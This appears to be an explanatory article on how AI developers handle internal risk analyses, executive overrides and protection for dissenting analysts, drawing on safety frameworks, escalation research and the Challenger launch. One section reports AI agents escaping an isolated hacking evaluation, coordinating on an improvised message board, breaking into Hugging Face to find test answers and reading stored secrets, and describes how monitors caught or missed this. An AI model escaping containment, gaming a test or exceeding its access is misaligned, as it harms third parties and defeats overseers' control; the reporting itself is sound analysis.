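# Executives overriding internal risk analyses, and protections for dissenting analysts in AI development

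## Who analyses risk inside an AI company, and who can overrule them?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people to find out what could go wrong with those models. Executives decide what to do with the findings. An analyst may conclude that the company should withhold or delay a model, and the chief executive may release it anyway. A dissenting analyst is an employee or contractor whose risk assessment contradicts the course leaders have chosen.

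A risk analyst's influence depends first on the company's safety framework, the published rules that set out which risks the company tests for, which safeguards each result requires, and who decides. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily and can rewrite them, though California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI now also call for similar documents.

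### What the analysts produce

Developers divide risk work in different ways. OpenAI (2025) described its teams in an account of its practices for the Paris AI summit. Alignment researchers worked on systems that reliably follow human intent. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, watched how models behaved in use and acted against violations. A preparedness team measured whether new models had become capable of catastrophic harm. Security staff guarded the model weights, the trained numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. Policy staff worked on rules for users and relations with governments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains.

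Risk analysis starts with test results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers assess the risk of biological weapons by checking what critical information a model will supply at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals, and they treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

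Staff turn these results into documents. The company publishes a system card with a model, which describes what it tested and found. Inside OpenAI, a Capabilities Report collects the test results, and a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its released models and explains whether the company thinks their benefits justify their risks. An objection to a launch has no fixed form and may be a paragraph in one of these reports, a comment in a review, or a memo to the chief executive.

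An analyst's objection may concern what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, or whether the remaining risk is worth running. An analyst who has spent two months testing a model probably knows more than the chief executive about its abilities and safeguards. She has no such advantage in judging whether the remaining risk is worth running, because that depends on what the company and everyone else stand to gain and lose.

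### Who recommends, who decides, who can reverse

OpenAI set out its decision rights in an appendix to the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still applying the framework's thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two levels, for cyberattack capability.

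Under the 2025 text, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different departments reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

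The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, under Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, it arranged for company leadership to brief the members on safety evaluations. Members can request more information only if they know what to ask for.

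OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. The appendix does not require the chief executive to record why he or she rejected a recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, partly fills that gap by committing the company to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. OpenAI's latest wording on the advisory group's role is looser. Under the 2025 text, the group reviews every covered launch, but in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post about safety reviews at each stage of development, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The difference may reflect loose drafting in a blog post or a change in practice.

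Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the colleagues' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members. A dissenting comment therefore reaches the directors even if the chief executive rejects it, but only after the decision.

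Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. For a launch between two reports, the main check is the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, with comments from colleagues |
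| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can reverse | The board, by express power | No express power; the board keeps its ordinary authority, and the Trust can demand an outside review |
| What goes on record | Reports to the group, its decision and reasons; a justification for accepting the risk | Risk Report, internal comments and decision; a redacted public version |

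Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about procedure. Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, were to approve a response plan once a model neared a dangerous capability. Meta's framework of the same month left release decisions to senior leaders after an internal review. xAI's August 2025 framework provided for "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. An outsider cannot trace from these editions how a tester's objection would reach the board.

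### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, an analyst at Anthropic could cite the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The commitment allowed some flexibility. Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels."

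Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, made the promise to delay depend on what rivals do. Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

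Anthropic still makes a firm commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that accompany a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research.

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
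- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions match theirs.

The policy contains no promise to wait in the remaining case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. That helps an executive who already wants to pause, but an analyst trying to persuade a reluctant executive can no longer quote a commitment to do so.

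The analyst has gained something too, because the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests in large part on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute on AI governance, points out that the reports also let the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. The weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the argument plays "a major role", and the policy assigns judgement calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would then need approval.

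Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

### One launch, step by step

Suppose OpenAI has built a new coding model, and an analyst who runs the cyberattack tests thinks it is too dangerous to release. Under the procedure in OpenAI's 2025 framework, her objection can be dropped at any step.

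1. The product team presents the model as a minor update. The framework covers an update only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. In doubtful cases the advisory group rules, but if nobody raises a doubt, no fresh review takes place.

2. The model does go through testing, and its scores come out just under the level that OpenAI fixed beforehand as a warning sign. The analyst writes that with better software tools around it the model would have passed the mark. The Capabilities Report should include noteworthy observations, and whoever compiles it judges what is noteworthy.

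3. The advisory group reads her note. It can order deeper tests, for instance by outside experts. It can also conclude from the scores that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides.

4. The group orders the deeper tests, which bear her out: the model has reached the "High" level, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release. She now argues that the planned monitoring would miss too many attackers. The group may disagree with her, and in doing so it may count the risk that other companies' models already pose.

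5. The group sides with her and recommends a delay. The chief executive may reject the recommendation, or may have decided before the group finished.

6. The board's committee can review the launch and the board can reverse it. Neither has to examine every decision, and nothing in the text entitles the analyst to a hearing. She can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report a violation or a problem in how the company applies the framework. A launch that followed every step is not obviously a violation, however wrong she thinks it.

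The framework is ambiguous about the fifth step. In the body, OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it makes the advisory group responsible for assessing whether they do. In the appendix, it lets the chief executive accept "any residual risks". If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive launches anyway, it is unclear whether the chief executive has legitimately overruled the group or the company has broken its promise.

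### Override, suppression and retaliation

An override is a decision to go ahead despite having received a negative internal analysis, as when a chief executive receives a recommendation to delay and launches anyway.

Suppression means stopping, narrowing, burying or defunding an analysis so that a negative finding is never made or is not passed on. If a manager deletes the analyst's note from the Capabilities Report to keep the launch on schedule, the manager has suppressed it, but the chief executive has not overridden it because they never saw it. A case falls between suppression and overriding if the advisory group considers the note in good faith, rejects it, and sends up a recommendation to launch that doesn't mention it. Nobody has suppressed the note, but the person with the final say does not know that a tester objected.

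Retaliation is dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming a worker for raising a concern. It can follow an override or a suppression, but it can also happen to someone whose advice the company took. Most disputes are about whether the worker was harmed for raising the concern or for some other reason. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 and said that they had mishandled sensitive information, which the three dispute. Koch (2026) recounts the case in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary that takes the researchers' side.

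### When is an override defensible?

Executives are responsible for deciding, and they can have legitimate reasons to overrule a risk analyst. The analyst studies one danger closely, while the chief executive has to weigh it against other dangers, the benefits to users and evidence from elsewhere in the company. Analysts also raise false alarms, and if any objection could stop a launch, the most cautious person in the company would have a veto. But the company profits from the launch while people outside it bear much of the risk, so the chief executive's confidence is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking. Outsiders seldom know enough to judge the decision itself. They have a better chance of checking whether the decision-maker read the analysis, answered it, recorded the answer and left it open to appeal.

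Executives should read the risk analysis itself, or at least a summary by someone with no stake in the launch date. Anthropic's procedure is better than OpenAI's on this point because the chief executive receives internal critics' comments along with the report. OpenAI's advisory group must give leadership a recommendation, the applicable risks and a rationale, but these may not include the tester's own words. A chief executive who arranges not to see an analysis is suppressing it, which goes beyond overriding it.

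An executive's answer has to address the analyst's claim. If she found that monitoring misses a third of attacks, the executive could reply, "We repeated the test with the new filter and it missed one in fifty," or "We accept your figure and will sell only to vetted customers." "We take safety very seriously" would not address her finding. The executive may also concede the risk and argue that the benefits outweigh it, which is a respectable reply if it names the benefits and the people who would bear the harm.

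The record of a launch decision should be written before the launch and include any dissent. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether a risk was carefully considered, and whoever writes the account after an accident will have an interest in how it reads. Access to the record also matters. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees; before July 2026, its rule was to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. It also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

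An appeal needs someone who did not make the decision, has the power to reverse it, and can act in time. OpenAI's board formally has that power, but an analyst cannot compel the board to use it. Hotlines and third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models or check safety practices) can pass her objection on, but they cannot stop a launch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the access that OpenAI agreed to give four such evaluators in November 2026. Timing matters most when a company intends to publish a model's weights, because it cannot recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

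## Why would a leader committed to a project not want more negative analysis?

Leaders resist negative analysis even though they can ignore it, and one more report would seem to take little beyond staff time. This is partly because of errors of judgement and organisational habits that researchers have described since the 1970s. But even a clear-headed executive can have a reason to resist, because a company that bears only some of the harm from its mistakes can be better off not finding out about them.

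### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes put more into a failing project because they chose it themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company whose income was falling. Some students chose whether the consumer or industrial product line would get an extra $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results. For some students, the chosen line had recovered. For others, it had kept losing money while the other line recovered. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students put far more into a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

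Staw called this escalation of commitment. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, give the usual explanation, which is that people need to justify their first choice, and cutting the money would mean admitting it was a mistake. The process can repeat because, as Staw (1981) pointed out in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, a person who has suffered a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing more. An executive who approved an expensive training run and promised investors a launch date is in much the same position as the students who had picked the losing line.

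The experiment has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario in Polish to 365 people and found no effect of personal responsibility. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing better. The study omitted a step in which the original students wrote a short justification of their first choice, which may matter if self-justification drives the effect. The earlier replication attempts it lists had mixed results, and one found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. A later preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but it would be a mistake to assume it in every executive who continues a project.

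Even when people escalate, they don't seem to avoid bad news. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, ran three experiments in which participants could choose further information after an investment had gone badly. Participants responsible for the investment were no more likely than the others to choose information that favoured it. But they rated the information in favour of reinvesting more highly, and this bias accounted for part of the extra money they put in. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people who want to appear objective can easily ask for both sides, but may not notice that they are finding more faults in the unwelcome one. Escalation therefore explains overrides better than suppression, because a committed leader may commission the analysis, read it carefully and find it unconvincing.

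### Organisational silence

Staff often stop passing bad news upwards without being told to. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked why workforces keep quiet about problems that many employees can see, and traced the silence to managers. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, describes how it develops. Managers, like most people, dislike criticism, and they tend to find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from a subordinate. Many also assume, without saying so, that staff mostly look after themselves and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers set up few ways to report bad news, consult people who are likely to agree, and show annoyance with those who don't. Staff discuss this among themselves and conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless, and the managers then mistake their silence for consensus.

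The evidence for this theory is modest. Morrison and Milliken report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to speak openly. A 2003 follow-up study, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, was based on interviews with 40 employees. Morrison and Milliken acknowledge that staff can exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If someone dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may wrongly assume that one caused the other and spread the story.

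Some AI researchers have described a similar reluctance. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. According to a New York Times report in The Irish Times, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist. But after the resignation, staff at several companies urged their top executives to pause development, so the fear was not universal or permanent.

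### Challenger: how a warning lost its force

Leaders also give a warning less weight when no harm followed earlier ones. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to O-rings after earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" but found people who followed their procedures.

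After a flight with damage, engineers worked out the cause and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle flew again. NASA took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. In this way, Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, it "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". She called this process the normalisation of deviance. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says that behaviour an outsider would consider a plain departure from the rules becomes normal to the people inside.

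The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had classed the O-ring since December 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of O-ring damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and the senior officials responsible for launching did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

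The space shuttle's record before Challenger's last flight was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but if every launch had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of seeing 24 successes in a row. An AI company that releases several models over its testers' objections and sees no catastrophe has similarly weak evidence that its releases are safe.

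### The reversed burden of proof

The evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

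Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back, and now the lack of it counted against them.

Thiokol's team left the call for a planned five minutes and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, with sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. The senior manager present, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call, conceded that temperature was a concern, described the data as inconclusive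 and recommended a launch.

Lund later explained to the Presidential Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that the rocket was safe to fly, but that evening the engineers had to show that it was not. Inconclusive data, which would normally have stopped the launch, now allowed it. Nobody could have met the new standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that five of the seals held on the day, so even a "proof" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

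The managers had reasonable arguments. No existing rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, and Mulloy objected to writing one on the eve of a launch. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which cast doubt on cold as the cause. An O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though the test used a rig rather than a real joint. Hardy testified that everyone had been free to speak, and when a NASA manager asked at the end whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide otherwise.

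Their treatment of the dispute afterwards is harder to defend. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, did not tell the officials who had the authority to launch. They thought the matter was theirs to decide and that they had settled it. The director of their NASA centre heard only that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that the two sides had resolved the issue. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

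A safety framework also determines who has the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's 2025 procedure, if a model scores just below a danger threshold, an analyst who suspects it is more capable than the score suggests has to make the case for further tests. If the product team instead had to show that the model was below the threshold, the same ambiguous score would delay the release.

### What an AI company stands to lose

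Competition lowers the value of a warning even to a leader who cares only about the public, as in Anthropic's argument for making its promise to delay depend on what rivals do. The companies could try to slow down together, and The Irish Times reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that he was willing to. But it also reported that the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree on a pause, and that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models.

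According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list their shares within a year. Delaying a model can lower the price investors will pay. A company that sells shares to the public must also tell buyers about material risks, so an executive who receives an alarming analysis has to disclose it, show that it is immaterial, or hide it. The executive doesn't face that choice if nobody has examined the danger. But a listing also creates some pressure for more analysis, because directors and underwriters may need to show that they investigated the company with reasonable care.

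Written warnings can also be used against a company in ordinary lawsuits. If a model injures people, their lawyers can demand internal documents, and a company whose analyst predicted the injury in a memo will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. In many American states, a jury can add punitive damages if the company knew of a danger and consciously disregarded it. Avoiding the analysis doesn't fully protect the company, since a court may decide that a careful developer would have tested for the danger. But the claimant would then have to establish what the test would have found. Courts have largely not settled how these rules apply to frontier models.

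An executive does not have to be unusually callous to respond to such pressures. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes a role-playing exercise in which groups acting as a company's managers decided what to do about a dangerous drug. Of the 57 groups given no special instructions about their role, none took the drug off the market, and 79% took active steps to keep it on sale. In a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called that decision irresponsible. No real patients or profits were at stake, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often real boards do this, but it suggests that people acting as managers accept decisions they would condemn as outsiders.

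### A worked example

Suppose a launch is worth 100 to a company and the model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A flaw would cost society 600, including 150 to the company through lawsuits and lost customers. For simplicity, assume society gains nothing from the launch beyond the company's 100, and the only alternative is to cancel, which is worth zero.

Without any test, the expected value of launching is 100 − 0.10 × 150 = 85 for the company and 100 − 0.10 × 600 = 40 for society, so both are better off with the launch.

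The company could then add a free test that catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm in 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like the company's, 100 have a flaw, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after an alarm is 80/170, or 47%. After an alarm, the company expects 100 − 0.47 × 150, or about +29, from launching, while society expects 100 − 0.47 × 600, or about −182.

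The company would launch whether or not the test raised an alarm, so the test is worth nothing to the company. If the company cancelled after every alarm, the test would raise society's expected gain by 31, from 40 to 71.

A larger penalty for ignoring a recorded alarm can give the company a reason not to run the test at all. Suppose a court would charge it 250 instead of 150 if it launched despite a recorded alarm and the flaw then did harm. Launching after an alarm would now lose money on average, so a company that had run the test wouldn't launch if the alarm went off. It would expect to make 80 overall with the test, compared with 85 if it skipped it.

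To reverse this, the higher charge has to apply whether or not the company ran the test. The company cancels after an alarm if a flaw would cost it more than about 212 (100/0.47), which is roughly 35% of the total harm, up from the original 25%. Above that point, it gains from testing. A court could also keep the charge at 150 for a company whose test came back clean, and charge 250 if the company launched without testing or despite an alarm.

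| What the company pays if a flaw does harm | Company's expected value without the test | With the test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 in every case | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 250 after an ignored alarm, otherwise 150 | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| 250 in every case | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 250 after an ignored alarm or an untested launch, 150 after a clean test | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| 600 in every case | 40 | 71 | +31 |

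The example leaves out repairs, which matter a good deal. After an alarm, the company would pay up to about 71 for a fix that removed the flaw. It therefore has good reason to run tests that lead to cheap fixes, and AI companies do run many tests. It would rather not have analysis that can only lead to a long delay or a cancellation. Bankruptcy also limits liability, since 35% of the harm from a large enough catastrophe would exceed everything the company owns.

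### The case for less analysis

A leader can have honest reasons to turn down further analysis, and the same numbers illustrate several of them. Of the 170 alarms, 90 were false, so an executive who dismissed every one would be right more often than wrong about whether the model had a flaw. The conclusion also depends on how common flaws are. If only 2% of models had one, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw to just 14%, and society itself would gain about 16 from a launch. An executive and an analyst who disagree about that rate can both reason correctly from the same test result and reach opposite recommendations.

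More analysis also brings quickly diminishing returns. Suppose the company runs a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it. If it uses both results in the way best for society, society's expected gain rises only from 71 to 71.1. A delay that reduced the launch's value by even 1% would outweigh that increase. The company, which pays 150 for a flaw, would gain about 2 from having both tests, because it would cancel after two alarms but not after one. So a leader who asks for a second opinion is not necessarily stalling. Delay also affects users, who have to wait for whatever good the model would do them.

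Safety staff have biases too. People who believe that AI is very dangerous are more likely to take jobs studying the danger. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, according to The Irish Times. If he is right, almost any delay that lowered the risk would be justified, but a leader who thinks the figure is far too high won't change their mind after one more test of one model. An analyst also risks more blame for missing a flaw than for delaying a sound product. The bias that Schultze and colleagues found could presumably also affect an analyst who has publicly predicted harm and now has to judge evidence that the model is safe.

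These reasons apply to reassuring studies as much as to alarming ones. A leader short of time would cut the studies least likely to change the decision, and could do so before anyone had seen a result. Canceling a study after a bad preliminary finding and then launching is more suspicious.

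## When have executives gone ahead against internal warnings?

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. In July, agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman described the e-mails in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September).

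The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised the concern. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes only from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, doesn't name the executives who replied. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. That doesn't establish that either Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply.

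OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company was committed to safety, took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He did not deny the exchange in his printed remarks.

Despite the headline, the executives did read the warning before overriding it, because they replied to it. But their reply was about the release date, not the employees' claim that the monitoring was inadequate. They could have argued that the monitoring was adequate, or that more of it would cost too much for the danger it removed. If they made either argument, it hasn't been made public.

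Members of Congress have since taken up the e-mails. In August, Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it monitored the agents during the attack and whether models under evaluation ran by default on an unmonitored system, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight letter to OpenAI*. He called the reply insufficient. After the Times article, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote again on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had left out the employees' warnings, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked for answers by 13 November.

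### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards and on machines that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models, running as agents, got online anyway, pooled their work on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and nobody had instructed it to. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, and announced this publicly the next day. It says that its customers' data was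 unaffected.

Staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents moving through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and the evaluations resumed.

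According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If so, they didn't override the May observation, because it never reached them. On-call staff, not executives, let the evaluation run in June. These failures call for a different remedy from the case in the e-mails. Clearer escalation rules could have brought the May observation to leaders, but the two employees had already got their message to the top.

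OpenAI accepts some blame. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have". Outsiders have had limited means of checking the weeks before the attack. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, only of events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out May and June. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticises OpenAI's report for not explaining its employees' reasoning. So it is hard to tell why the people who saw the June alert thought it safe to go on.

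### Would the monitoring have helped?

The employees' general complaint was probably justified, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Before the attack, the company had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations from which the agents escaped. It isn't public whether the employees had asked for these particular monitors or had these tests in mind.

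OpenAI estimated in August that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 29 October it reported the results of running its upgraded system on the agents' recorded behaviour. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to step in.

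The replay somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have worked. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI wrote in August that it had used its investigation's findings to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the executives had granted the employees' request, the company would have switched on an older system that nobody had tuned to detect agents leaving one another notes.

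OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the evaluation continued. The company has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff seem to have let activity continue unless the alarm was shown to be real.

A real escape in September is better evidence than the replay. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. But the company had already been through a public scandal, and its responders had strong reason to stop. A review of earlier activity also found other unauthorised internet access that the monitors had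 missed.

The tests also lacked safeguards other than monitoring. OpenAI later found that running a model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. But a test of hacking ability needs some safeguards switched off, or it will measure the safeguards instead of the model. Monitoring can stay on because it doesn't make a model any less able to hack. The employees' request was therefore modest, since it would have used only computing power and perhaps some time, and OpenAI already used the basic technology elsewhere. Even to someone who didn't know about the attack, a release date would seem an insufficient reason to go without monitoring.

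### Security warnings since 2022

The e-mails fit a longer series of complaints. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security practices with OpenAI's top leaders and board, beginning before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). The staff argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, and several former employees said they were not surprised. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach to security.

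OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board in April 2023 that a hacker had broken in, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). Some employees feared that China or another power was trying to steal the company's technology. The leaders judged that the attacker had no links to a foreign government and that national security was not at risk, so they did not inform the FBI. They did not tell the public either, because the hacker had not reached user or partner data.

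Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager working on AI safety, then warned the leadership that OpenAI was doing too little to keep out foreign attackers. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI also disagree about why he later lost his job. Based on what is publicly known, the leaders' decision may have been sound. They gave a reason that related to the staff's fear, while the executives who answered the 2026 e-mails apparently did not.

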